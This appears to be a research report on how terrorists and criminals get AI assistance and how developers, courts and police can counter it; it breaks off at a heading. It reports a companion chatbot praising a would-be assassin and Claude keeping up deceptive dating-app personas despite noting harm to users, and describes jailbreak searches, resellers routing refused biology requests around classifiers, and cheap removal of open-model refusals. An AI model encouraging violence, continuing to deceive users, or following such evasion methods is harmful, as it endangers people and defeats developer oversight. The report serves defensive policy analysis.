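Jaswant Singh Chail received encouragement from a mainstream companion app, Replika. On Christmas Day 2021 he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II in revenge for a 1919 massacre by British troops in India. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion he had created on the app. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. Tests of whether an AI system can help with weapons would not have recorded this encouragement.

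These cases are known because police searched the attackers' devices and accounts. An attacker who rents access under another person's name leaves fewer such records, so direct use is overrepresented among publicly known cases. Even so, none of these three men needed a seller to get a chatbot to respond.

### Does efficiency amount to new capability?

Most of what the former Boko Haram members described sounds more like AI speeding up the group's existing work than giving it new capabilities. The group could already identify captured weapons by asking Islamic State, and AI gave it the answer sooner. It also already built bombs and attacked bases. HSToday reports that the group's use of AI remains conventional, although some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons.

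The trench assault is harder to classify. It seems like a new capability, since ISWAP could not cross the trenches before and reportedly could afterwards. But motorcycle jumping is an old skill, and a determined group might have learned it from a video or worked it out. The chatbot may have supplied the idea, or only the confidence to try it.

Explosives are the best reason to doubt that AI is harmless when it only makes militants more efficient. "Trial and error can kill you," a commander told Juelich. "AI gives you accuracy." In an invented example, a group has three bomb-makers, needs 30 trials to perfect a design and loses a bomb-maker in every ten trials. It would run out of bomb-makers just as it finished. If advice cut the number of trials to ten, the group would have a working design and two people left to build it, so advice that only saved time and mistakes would let it run a bombing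 campaign. Bad advice could just as easily increase the losses.

The interviews are evidence against the belief that jihadists have been slow to adopt AI and use it mainly for propaganda. Former members said training began in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Researchers who study terrorists online see propaganda because that is what groups publish. They would find no trace of a bomb-maker asking an AI questions in a camp. Juelich also thinks that groups have reasons to conceal how they use AI.

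Boko Haram may still be unusual. Bacon thinks al-Shabaab is a little behind because American air strikes have made it wary of phones and the internet, and because it is already trying to absorb drones. She is not confident this lag will last, since the same pressure might push the group towards AI. According to Juelich's report, as quoted by ASIS International, similar training "has likely reached other affiliates" of Islamic State. That is a reasonable inference from how the network shares skills, but the interviews come from one country.

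Juelich's findings are compatible with forecasts of modest effects, because a group can use AI every day and become only somewhat more dangerous. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief released the same day as her study, predicts that AI may empower individual terrorists but its overall effect will be more restrained than pessimists fear. Daniel Byman, who co-wrote it, hosted the podcast and called her research "groundbreaking". For an insurgency that already kills large numbers of people, though, even a modest improvement in capability could mean many more deaths.

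### Comparing the four routes

| Route | Evidence that violent actors use it | What the user needs | Main drawback for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use of ordinary chatbots | Police findings on individual attackers; interviews with former Boko Haram members | An account | Refusals, and records that police may obtain |
| Free sharing among supporters | An infiltrated forum, a circulated guide and observations of shared prompts | Access to the right online channel | Unreliable advice and infiltration |
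| Training by allies | Interviews with former members of both Boko Haram factions | A relationship with a group that has the skill | Dependence on people who may have to travel |
| Purchase from criminals | No well-documented case | Money and a seller who delivers | Fraud and exposure |

Direct use of AI has the broadest support, because it appears among lone attackers as well as in an insurgency. Training by allies seems to have helped a group the most, but the detailed evidence comes from a single study. There is good evidence that supporters share advice freely, but much less evidence on whether anyone used that advice in an attack. Purchase from criminals has the least support, but it is also the route that investigators would find hardest to detect, so the strength of the evidence may not match how often militants use each route.

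The routes overlap. Boko Haram's units used ordinary chatbots directly, on accounts that allies helped manage, and asked for advice online when a model refused. An observer who saw only the accounts might conclude that the group had taught itself.

Violent groups have bought guns and false papers from criminals because few of their supporters could supply them. Ordinary AI products often answer these groups' questions, and supporters give free advice for when they don't. A criminal seller therefore has most to offer someone who wants help with a subject that models usually refuse, has no capable supporters and cannot run a modified open model. A small cell planning a bombing could fit that description. A large insurgency is less likely to need rented access, but it could pay a specialist and protect them on its own territory. Former Boko Haram members said that skilled people were what they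 lacked.

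## What AI developers, resellers and model hosts can do

A cell that rents a jailbroken commercial model depends on several legitimate companies that unknowingly carry its questions. The developer trains the model and usually runs it. A cloud provider such as Microsoft may sell access to business customers, some of which are resellers that offer several companies' models through one account. A criminal seller gets in somewhere in this chain, using an account in a false name or a credential stolen from a real customer. A modified open model instead goes from the developer's published file to a repository such as Hugging Face, and then to a private computer or a company that runs models for other people.

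| Legitimate party | What it can observe | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Prompts and answers it keeps, payments, login patterns | The people behind a reseller's account |
| Cloud provider | Which customer's credentials are in use, and how heavily | Whether that customer sent the request |
| Business whose credentials a seller has stolen | Its own bill and usage records | The thief, unless it checks them |
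| Lawful reseller | Its customers' accounts and payments, and any requests it logs | What customers do with the answers |
| Repository for open models | Uploads, descriptions and download counts | Everything after the download |
| Company that runs open models for others | Accounts, payments and any prompts it logs | Use on private hardware |

The developer often has the best evidence of what a dangerous customer wants, but the criminal seller has better evidence of the customer's identity. Sometimes the developer has neither, because the requests go through a zero-data-retention service, which keeps no record of them. Companies may want such a service to protect confidential data, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an unauthorised platform that used one to hide what its customers were asking.

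### Repairing jailbreaks, and the older models next door

When a developer fixes a jailbreak, the seller's customers lose access they have already paid for. Faster fixes raise the seller's cost per customer, but sellers can automate the search for a new jailbreak. Anthropic observed one AI company send more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its internal reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the few that worked in a larger operation. The company wanted training data rather than help with violence, but a jailbreak seller could search in the same way. Such a search is conspicuous, so a developer that watches for it may be able to act before the new jailbreak is on sale.

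The behavior of the Chinese AI company Zhipu is some of the better evidence that safeguards change what determined users do. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills but gave up when the model's safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. Strengthening the newest model's safeguards therefore achieves less if a nearly as capable model with weaker ones stays on sale.

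Pushing people towards weaker models still has some value. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher who had spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Its classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers, had blocked this work on the stronger models and left the researcher with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these had given mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The company was assessing its own product, but its judgement is plausible for models that old.

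Tighter safeguards also block some lawful requests. Fable 5 restricts a wide range of biological queries that could serve either medicine or weapons, and most people who ask them are presumably ordinary scientists. If a developer refuses too many of these queries, some of those scientists may turn to a reseller, and their payments would help keep the service running for violent buyers.

### A seller with many customers

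Anthropic investigated an account that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. The account was a relay through which a reseller passed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the work could help weaken a virus as well as preserve its defences.

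Pooling many customers in one account makes a dangerous customer harder to notice. Suppose someone sends 50 messages a day, five of them worrying. That is one message in ten in a personal account, but one in 2,000 in a relay account shared by 200 equally busy customers. The relay account looks like one very active user with varied interests. A classifier that checks each message separately works as well as before. But an investigator trying to piece together a plan must find the relevant questions, which may look harmless individually, among everyone else's.

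Pooling also means that one careless customer can cost all the others their access. Suppose each customer has a 1 per cent chance per month of doing something that gets the account banned. With 200 customers on one account, the chance of losing it in a given month is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If the seller spreads them over 20 accounts with ten customers each, it will lose about two accounts a month and can move those customers elsewhere. This protection fails if the developer can use one banned account to find the other 19, so detecting links between accounts matters more than banning any particular one.

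Anthropic found such a link in the relay case, where the operator had logged in through machines that Anthropic connected to a group of accounts it had already banned. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute a whole network to an organisation instead of removing accounts one at a time. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, however, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Watching one supplier can therefore expose several clients, but banning its accounts may not cut them off for long.

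The clearest case of a seller adapting began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, in countries where it does not offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the authorities and other affected AI companies. The platform's operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities.

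The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Before releasing an update, it tested that questions Claude would normally refuse did not reach Claude. The operator kept its customers, but Anthropic could no longer see the requests it most wanted to see.

Anthropic does not accuse any of these scientists of intending harm. Its summary of those behind the report's cases lists state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propagandists and politically motivated individuals, but no terrorist organisation. The cases are therefore good evidence that resellers can give people with sensitive projects access to restricted models, but they don't show that violent groups buy from them. A seller who depends on a few good accounts also has a reason to drop anyone who asks about bombs, or to move that person to a worse model.

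Buyers have reason to distrust relays. Anthropic found that relay operators often save their customers' conversations without permission and sell them as training data. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, sent surveillance data to an American company while believing it was going to Moonshot's model. In the make-or-buy comparison, these practices raise d, the chance that a purchase exposes the group. Publicising them might deter a cautious cell more than another round of bans would.

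Searches for accounts that resell access also flag legitimate customers. A university laboratory sharing an account can look like a relay, as can a small company whose staff all connect through the same private network. A developer that bans accounts on suspicion will cut off some of these customers, so it needs a way for them to explain how they use their accounts.

### Identity checks and vetted customers

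When Anthropic detects signs of resale, or of use from a country it does not serve, it can require the account holder to prove who they are, and it bans accounts that fail. The check is meant to stop a banned seller from opening another account. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, but it still burdens a dissident or journalist who has good reason not to give an AI company their passport.

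Sellers respond to identity checks by using false identities or somebody else's real one. The checks do little about stolen credentials, because the account belongs to a genuine customer who would pass. In one group of intrusions, Anthropic found that extortionists linked to the ShinyHunters collective had used a victim's stolen AI credential for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A cloud provider can interrupt this kind of misuse more effectively by looking for exposed credentials before criminals find them and warning customers when their usage suddenly changes. These measures burden lawful users very little.

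Developers can go further by offering their most capable models only to customers they have vetted. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that classifiers alone are not enough, because someone designing a painkiller and someone designing a poison may make the same request. It wants "trusted access" programmes based on the customer's institution and record, along with enough data retention to notice misuse. It had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the general public, while seven Chinese laboratories had targeted its publicly available models. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since a model with few users has few accounts that could be stolen.

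Vetting works better against violent groups than against states. The virologists on the chikungunya platform had real institutions behind them and might have passed a check of scientific credentials alone. A four-person cell with no laboratory or publications would have to corrupt or rob someone who had them, which is much harder than paying for a subscription. Vetting also disadvantages competent people without the right affiliation, such as independent researchers, as well as scientists in countries the developer does not serve.

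### Taking a reseller to court

Microsoft's case against a network it calls Storm-2139 is the best example of a company pursuing resellers itself. The case concerns the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* dates the discovery of the abuse to July 2024. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network collected customer credentials exposed on public websites, used them to get into accounts, altered what the models would do and resold the access.

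Microsoft divides the network into three groups. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users generated the images. The images were largely sexual and often showed celebrities. CyberScoop reports that thousands of the images violated Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules. Microsoft doesn't allege any connection with violence, but a violent group would want the same division of labour, because users needed none of the creators' skill and the providers gave them detailed instructions.

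In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The case was sealed until mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the operation depended on. The lawsuit also helped Microsoft identify the defendants. Members of the network speculated online about who the defendants were, and some published personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Others apparently wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. One such message claimed that a service in the network had more than 3,500 users, but the sender had an obvious reason to exaggerate other people's conduct.

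In February 2025 Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* named four defendants, whom Microsoft places in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

Microsoft says the action disrupted the group and created "a powerful deterrent impact among its members". The seizure stopped one website. The evidence of deterrence is weaker, because it consists of what members wrote in the first weeks, and frightened people can still move to another service. Microsoft named defendants seven months after the discovery, although it had cut off the access it knew about well before then. A judgment from Virginia is also unlikely to affect a defendant in Iran.

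Unlike most of the other measures, the lawsuit placed almost no burden on lawful users, who did not have to show identification or put up with more refusals. It probably also made customers more nervous, since a seller who cannot keep his own name secret is unlikely to protect theirs. Companies can use this method only when a seller has infrastructure under a court's jurisdiction, and few will pay for a lawsuit against a reseller with 200 customers.

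### Telling other companies

teiss reports evidence that Storm-2139 also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says more generally that threat activity is rarely limited to one platform and that people may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described a growing number of such cases, including a group of banned accounts that used ChatGPT for help with phishing.

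A company that bans a seller without telling anyone mostly moves the problem to a competitor. Sharing what it knows makes it harder for the seller to move. In April 2026 Anthropic uncovered a studio in China running more than 20 dating apps, on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. The studio also used a second company's model to suggest messages for its human workers and a third's to create profile pictures. The deception was not visible within individual conversations, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned harm to the user, for instance when someone disclosed a serious illness, but its replies stayed in character. Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI companies and gave Apple and Google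 details of how the apps evaded review.

Sharing findings may have only a modest effect. According to the same report, Anthropic also shared its findings about the chikungunya platform, but the operator returned within days. A warning helps only if the recipient acts on it, and a company with looser rules may accept the operator as a customer anyway.

The companies also publish threat reports, which are the source of most of what outsiders know about banned sellers. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic (2025) described a shop for stolen payment cards, a romance-scam bot and a synthetic identity service, all built with AI. A later analysis by Anthropic covers 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic says these are only the cases with enough detail to study, so the number doesn't measure how much abuse there is. The companies choose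 what to publish and benefit from looking vigilant, so the most credible parts of the reports are admissions of failure, such as the operator's quick return.

If companies share information about banned customers, a person banned by mistake could lose access to every major model at once, with no obvious place to appeal. Companies can limit this harm by exchanging technical signs of resale, such as shared servers and payment patterns, rather than private conversations, and by requiring each recipient to do its own check before banning anyone. An immediate threat to life is an exception, because the content of the conversation is what matters then.

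### Models nobody can recall

None of these measures works on a modified open model running on a private computer. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that a company can withdraw a closed model if a government considers it a security concern, but anyone with a copy of an open model and enough computing power can keep using it. He cites researchers who removed nearly all refusals from a 70-billion-parameter open model for less than $200.

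Hadley nonetheless supports open release. Organisations choose open models because they are cheap, keep data private and help them comply with local rules. Countries that will never build a leading AI company can run such models on their own equipment and under their own laws. These large benefits and the risk of misuse both arise because nobody else controls the model. The same technical setup that lets a hospital keep its records in the building also lets a violent group keep its questions from being read.

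Developers could try to make safeguards harder to remove. Casper (2025) says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that choosing training data carefully can improve resistance to tampering roughly tenfold. But current techniques still withstand only a few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining, which takes little work. Hadley wants every developer of a frontier open model to try removing its own safeguards and publish the result. If they are easy to remove and the model is very capable, he thinks the right response may be a controlled release or none at all. But he also thinks the safeguards on all current open models are probably removable. His proposal would therefore restrict every open model above some level of capability, and the main disagreement is over where to set that level. Publishing the test results would be worthwhile wherever it is set.

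Repositories can make modified models harder to find. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly retrained to lack safeguards, many of which a visitor could find by searching for obvious words. If the site removed them, uploaders would choose blander names or move elsewhere. A repository might detect renamed models by tracing which models derived from which others, as Lin and colleagues did to identify uncensored models. Committed users would still find copies, so removal would mainly affect beginners and lawful users such as novelists, security testers and the researchers who measure what these models will do.

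Companies that run open models for customers can do more to prevent misuse, because few small groups could run the largest models themselves. Hadley thinks these companies should carry out proportionate checks on customers who run models stripped of their safeguards at scale. For now, this duty would cover the most capable models, but not small models or those run on private machines. It also wouldn't cover providers in countries that decline to impose it. A co-founder of Cinder argues in War on the Rocks that AI companies should also monitor for misuse that falls short of an existential threat, and acknowledges that Cinder sells safety infrastructure to those companies.

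Resale of closed models may also contribute to the spread of open ones. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories used relay networks to collect Claude's answers and trained their own models on them, including three generations of Alibaba's Qwen. Its research suggests that a model trained this way can acquire dangerous abilities even when the collected answers contain little about biology or hacking, and that it does not acquire the safeguards. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so its claims call for some caution. If it is right, a reseller that serves no violent groups can still help create a free model that such a group later downloads.

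### A pre-mortem for the first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center published on October 15, spreads responsibility more widely than the companies' own frameworks do. It is written as if an attack has already happened, and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. It covers choices made throughout a model's life, outlines two hypothetical attacks and makes nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Antonia Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members, co-wrote the paper.

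Including distributors matters for the criminal route because a developer can do everything its framework requires and its model can still reach a violent group through a careless cloud customer or a host that does not vet its users. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports the paper's conclusion that what happens will depend largely on choices companies and governments are making now. Casper told Pazzanese the hope was that the paper would prevent such an attack or, failing that, make the debate afterwards better informed so that it would not happen again.

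He defined a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. He expects the harm to come through biology, chemistry or cyberattacks, the areas that companies and government institutes already test. The predictions cover only those three areas, so they exclude an attack with guns and bombs that kills 60 people, even if AI helped to plan it. The evidence of AI use in Juelich's own interviews is strongest for that kind of violence.

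Casper's most relevant prediction for criminal markets is that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. This fits the way Zhipu moved from a well-protected model to weaker ones, and a sensible jailbreak seller would do the same. An attack using a well-protected closed model that a skilled seller had broken would be evidence against the prediction. But after such an attack, people would be tempted to call the safeguards poor simply because they had failed. To test the prediction fairly, somebody would have to grade the leading models' safeguards beforehand.

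### What the law asks of them

Casper takes his thresholds from what he calls "certain frontier AI laws". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk using the figures of 50 people and a billion dollars. These risks include a model giving expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

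Signing the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a recognised way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to assess and reduce several risks, including help with mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, to keep monitoring models after release, and to report serious incidents. The chapter suggests measures such as limiting access to vetted users and holding back a model's weights at first.

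These rules fall mainly on the companies that train frontier models. Resellers that pass on requests and repositories that store files do not become frontier developers by doing so. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The incident rules are also better suited to harm that has already occurred. Under California's law, a developer that finds a relay with a worrying customer and bans it before anyone gets hurt would usually not have to report it.

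The federal government relies more on cooperation. Hadley describes an executive order of June 2, 2026 that told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified process for testing their cyber capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with the main laboratories for testing that covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that terrorist misuse should be a separate category in testing, because testing by type of weapon misses much of the help that terrorists want.

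Governments could go much further after an attack. Breaking Defense lists possible responses such as direct regulation of safety filters, compulsory data collection and limits on distributing models. These measures would burden every lawful user, including the many who chose an open model or a zero-retention service to keep their data private.

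## What police, courts and suppliers of materials can do

Police were closing criminal services long before anyone sold jailbroken AI, and researchers have measured the results. The most thorough evaluations concern sellers of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it fails. These sellers resemble AI sellers in that a month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, the customer needs no skill, and software does the work.

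### What earlier takedowns achieved

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, counted these attacks both with decoy machines that attackers had unknowingly used and from the running totals that sellers displayed on their websites. They then estimated how many attacks to expect each week, given the season and a rising trend, and looked for periods when the real number fell well short. Five such periods matched known events.

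| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large forum, closes its section for these services, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the service vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Seizure of the service Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

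This method may overstate the effect of policing, because the researchers looked for falls in attacks first and for explanations afterwards, and they had more than a dozen events to choose from. Several other court cases had no visible effect. Differences between countries make a causal link more believable. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell in the United States and much of Europe but not clearly in Russia, and attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined the December 2018 seizures using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. They also found only a temporary reduction, and one service soon returned at a new address.

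A larger campaign began in December 2022, when police from several countries seized 49 domains belonging to 48 services, about half of those then operating. They seized another 13 domains in May 2023. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found that attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent for at most six weeks after the December seizures. Some of that fall may have been seasonal, since attacks often drop around Christmas. The May seizures had no clear effect.

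Individual sellers suffered more than the market did. Of the 48 services seized in December, 23 never returned. The others returned after a median of one day, but with 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors. The two largest services, which accounted for over half of the attacks that sellers reported, survived both rounds.

Drug markets on the dark web recovered almost as quickly. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets*, followed five markets for 41 weeks before and 21 weeks after Operation Onymous, an international crackdown that closed three of them in November 2014. Sales fell for about two months and then rose well above their earlier level. Prices hardly changed, contrary to the theory that police action works like a tax that dealers pass on to customers. The data were too patchy for the tests that Collier and colleagues used, so the study describes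 trends but does not estimate how much the crackdown caused them.

Fraud can drive sellers away from online drug markets as effectively as police action can. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covers 39 markets and reports a drop of 627 sellers after the police's Operation Onymous and 910 after the closure of Evolution, whose administrators had stolen their users' money. Evolution was the largest market, though, so its closure was bound to affect many sellers.

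### LockBit's lost reputation

LockBit let other criminals, known as affiliates, use its ransomware in return for a fifth of each ransom. It accounted for a quarter of the world's ransomware attacks in 2023–24, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*. In February 2024 police seized 34 of its servers and used the group's website to publish what they had found. In May they named its leader, and there is now a $10 million reward for his capture.

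Gray, Manatova and colleagues (2025), in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, measured the damage using a database that unknown hackers leaked from LockBit a year after the operation. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 18 of 156 victims (11.5 per cent) paid, compared with 54 per cent before the operation. The researchers think the damage to LockBit's reputation drove skilled affiliates away.

The size of that fall is doubtful. The earlier rate comes from a snapshot that police published, and the number 80 appears in the comparison both as victims who paid and as affiliates who received money. Counting affiliates is safer. Before the operation, 80 of 194 had earned money, and afterwards 10 of 75 had, a fall from 41 to 13 per cent. Even this exaggerates the change, because the earlier affiliates had about two years to collect a ransom and the later ones had little more than four months. LockBit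 had also begun admitting almost anyone who paid $777. The decline is probably real, but nobody can say how much of it the police caused.

The disruption to LockBit lasted much longer than six weeks. The group dropped out of the ten most active in October 2024 and claimed no victims from June to November 2025, according to Bitdefender (2026). The leak, which apparently did not come from the police, may partly explain the months without claims. In the first quarter of 2026, LockBit claimed 163 victims and ranked fourth, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), which counts the gangs' own announcements. Only about a fifth of these victims were American, compared with more than half in the past, so LockBit may now be avoiding the United States, which pursued it hardest.

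Trend Micro's *Trend and customers reap benefits of strategic intelligence-first approach* (2024) adds that two popular criminal forums banned LockBit's leader after a quarrel over money shortly before the police operation, so the police attacked a reputation that was already damaged.

*The evolving threat landscape* (2026), Europol's annual assessment of internet crime, presents dark-web markets as resilient as a group but weak individually. Police closed Archetyp, a drug market with more than 600,000 users, in June 2025. Two other large markets then shut down, possibly because their administrators feared being next. A new market, BlackOps, opened in July with about 42,000 listings and had nearly 64,000 by the end of November. But Europol reports that markets now close sooner, before they can build up many users, and that administrators plan in advance how to delete everything and disappear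 with their customers' money, which has caused widespread mistrust. It gives no figures for how long markets last, so the claim that they close sooner rests on its analysts' judgement.

### Which results should apply to AI sellers

AI sellers will probably return even faster than denial-of-service sellers. In a presentation of their study, Collier and colleagues said that denial-of-service businesses depend on server managers, who are a good target because their work is tedious and low in status. An AI reseller needs only a website, some accounts and free software. If police seize the website, the operator can open another under a new name the same evening.

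The loss of customers is more likely to carry over, because people have to find the new name and decide whether to trust it. In the earlier example, a seller spread the cost of a $4,000 bypass over 200 customers at $20 each. If 80 to 90 per cent of them failed to follow the seller to a new site, the remaining 20 to 40 would have to pay $100 to $200 each. Publicity that makes customers doubt a seller could therefore achieve more than seizing the seller's equipment. LockBit is weaker evidence for this, because it had spent years building a brand it could not easily replace, while most AI services have little brand to lose.

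Takedowns would have to be frequent to keep supply low. A 30 per cent fall lasting six weeks, repeated every six months, lowers activity over the year by only about 7 per cent. The reduction would be smaller still if an operation worked less well than the one before it, as happened in May 2023.

The Cambridge researchers behind much of this work don't expect to eliminate the market. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), they say it would be a win if booter services, which sell denial-of-service attacks, changed from casual tools for teenagers into niche services for more committed criminals. That is a sensible goal for such attacks, but it is less reassuring when the feared customer is a terrorist, who is likely to be highly committed. Driving away casual buyers would still hurt a violent group, because those buyers pay most of the seller's costs, but the group might be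 among the last to leave.

### Decoys and informers

Police can also pose as sellers. Around the time of the December 2022 seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake websites offering denial-of-service attacks, mainly to make customers distrust the real services. The sites let people register and then warned them that such attacks were illegal. They drew 7,001 visits in two months, but interest faded after about a week. Dutch police were instead collecting intelligence when they secretly monitored Hansa, a dark-web market, as users arrived from a rival that other police had just closed.

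Decoys would suit AI services well, since customers expect unfamiliar brands and never meet the operator. Suppose police ran one in ten of the services a group might choose, and buying from the police always exposed the buyer. Under the earlier buying rule, this would raise the chance of exposure from 0.3 to 0.37, just enough to make the group build instead. The group would also need to know that decoys exist, so police would have to publicise some of them.

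A police-run model can't give real help with weapons, and one that refuses will soon look suspicious. Officers could take the customer's payment and then display a warning, as the British sites did at registration, or claim a technical fault while they investigate an alarming question. The longer they run the site, the more private conversations they collect from people who only wanted help with a fraud or an explicit story.

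An undercover agent can also create the plot he is supposed to detect. If government agents induced a crime, American prosecutors must prove that the defendant was already disposed to commit it. English judges can halt a prosecution if police went beyond offering an ordinary opportunity to break the law. Under either rule, a prosecution is fairly safe if a police website simply waited for customers, but not if an agent befriended an angry teenager, suggested an attack and offered a model that would help plan it. Renting an unrestricted model may not be a crime in itself, just as merely registering with a denial-of-service seller is not an offence in Britain. British police therefore visited about 50 people who had registered with one such service and warned them.

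Sellers and customers can be useful informers because they can give police information in return for a lighter sentence. The Mirai defendants received probation and community service after they helped investigators identify other suspects. A seller facing prison has a strong reason to report a customer who asked about explosives, and can help police identify that customer if the service kept records.

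### Payments and the places where buyers meet sellers

Payment tracing works best against less careful criminals. LockBit's 72 registered affiliates were supposed to pay their entry fee in cryptocurrency, and 29 of them chose Monero, which hides its transactions. Gray and colleagues could look for payments only from the 43 who chose Bitcoin. Criminals can also use mixers, which pool many people's money to disguise where it came from. In November 2025, Swiss and German police shut down Cryptomixer, which had handled more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016, and seized more than 12 terabytes of data. Until police obtained that data, the mixer's customers may have thought their payments were untraceable.

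A $20 subscription is too small to stand out, so investigators will probably learn more by tracing purchases from a suspect's wallet than by examining a seller's thousands of customers.

Blocking payments can also remove customers without identifying anyone. When PayPal closed accounts linked to denial-of-service sellers, only 11 per cent of the customers who had paid vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to earlier research that Collier and colleagues cite. A group planning a killing would presumably make the switch, so blocking payments would affect it mainly by reducing the seller's income.

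Police can put pressure on brokers, including the forums that introduce strangers and settle their disputes. Closing the HackForums section had the longest effect in the table, although it removed no seller. In November 2024 police also seized a website that reviewed denial-of-service services and made two arrests in Germany. Without reviews, buyers have more trouble telling a working service from a scam. According to Europol, though, users of forums that have been shut down are moving to smaller, invitation-only groups. Both undercover officers and cells with no criminal contacts will find those groups hard to enter.

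### What a seller has to know

American law has two main offences of material support for terrorism. The first is helping with any of a long list of violent acts, knowing or intending that the help will serve that purpose. The second is helping a foreign organisation that the government has designated as terrorist. To commit the second offence, a seller must know about the designation or know that the group engages in terrorism, but need not want an attack to happen, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Material support includes services, training and expert advice, so paid access to an AI model could qualify. The second offence does not cover help to a lone attacker with no link to a designated group.

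An operator who never checks who the customers are is hard to convict on a terrorism charge. American courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but only if the defendant believed that a fact was very probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it. An operator who thinks that one customer in 10,000 is a terrorist does not believe that any particular customer probably is. In *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a civil case from 2023, the Supreme Court declined to hold social media companies liable for an Islamic State attack merely because the group had used services open to everyone. A seller of stolen AI accounts could try a similar argument against a terrorism charge, but could still go to prison for selling the accounts.

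Other countries can convict suppliers who knew less. Britain punishes people who provide money or property when they have "reasonable cause to suspect" that it may be used for terrorism, and its Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that they need not actually have suspected this. It is unclear whether access to a chatbot counts as property. The German court that convicted the seller of the Munich gunman's pistol had to find only that he was negligent to hold him responsible for the deaths. Prosecutors would find it harder to prove that an AI seller was negligent, because a chatbot has many more uses than a pistol sold in secret.

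### Would heavier penalties make criminals refuse?

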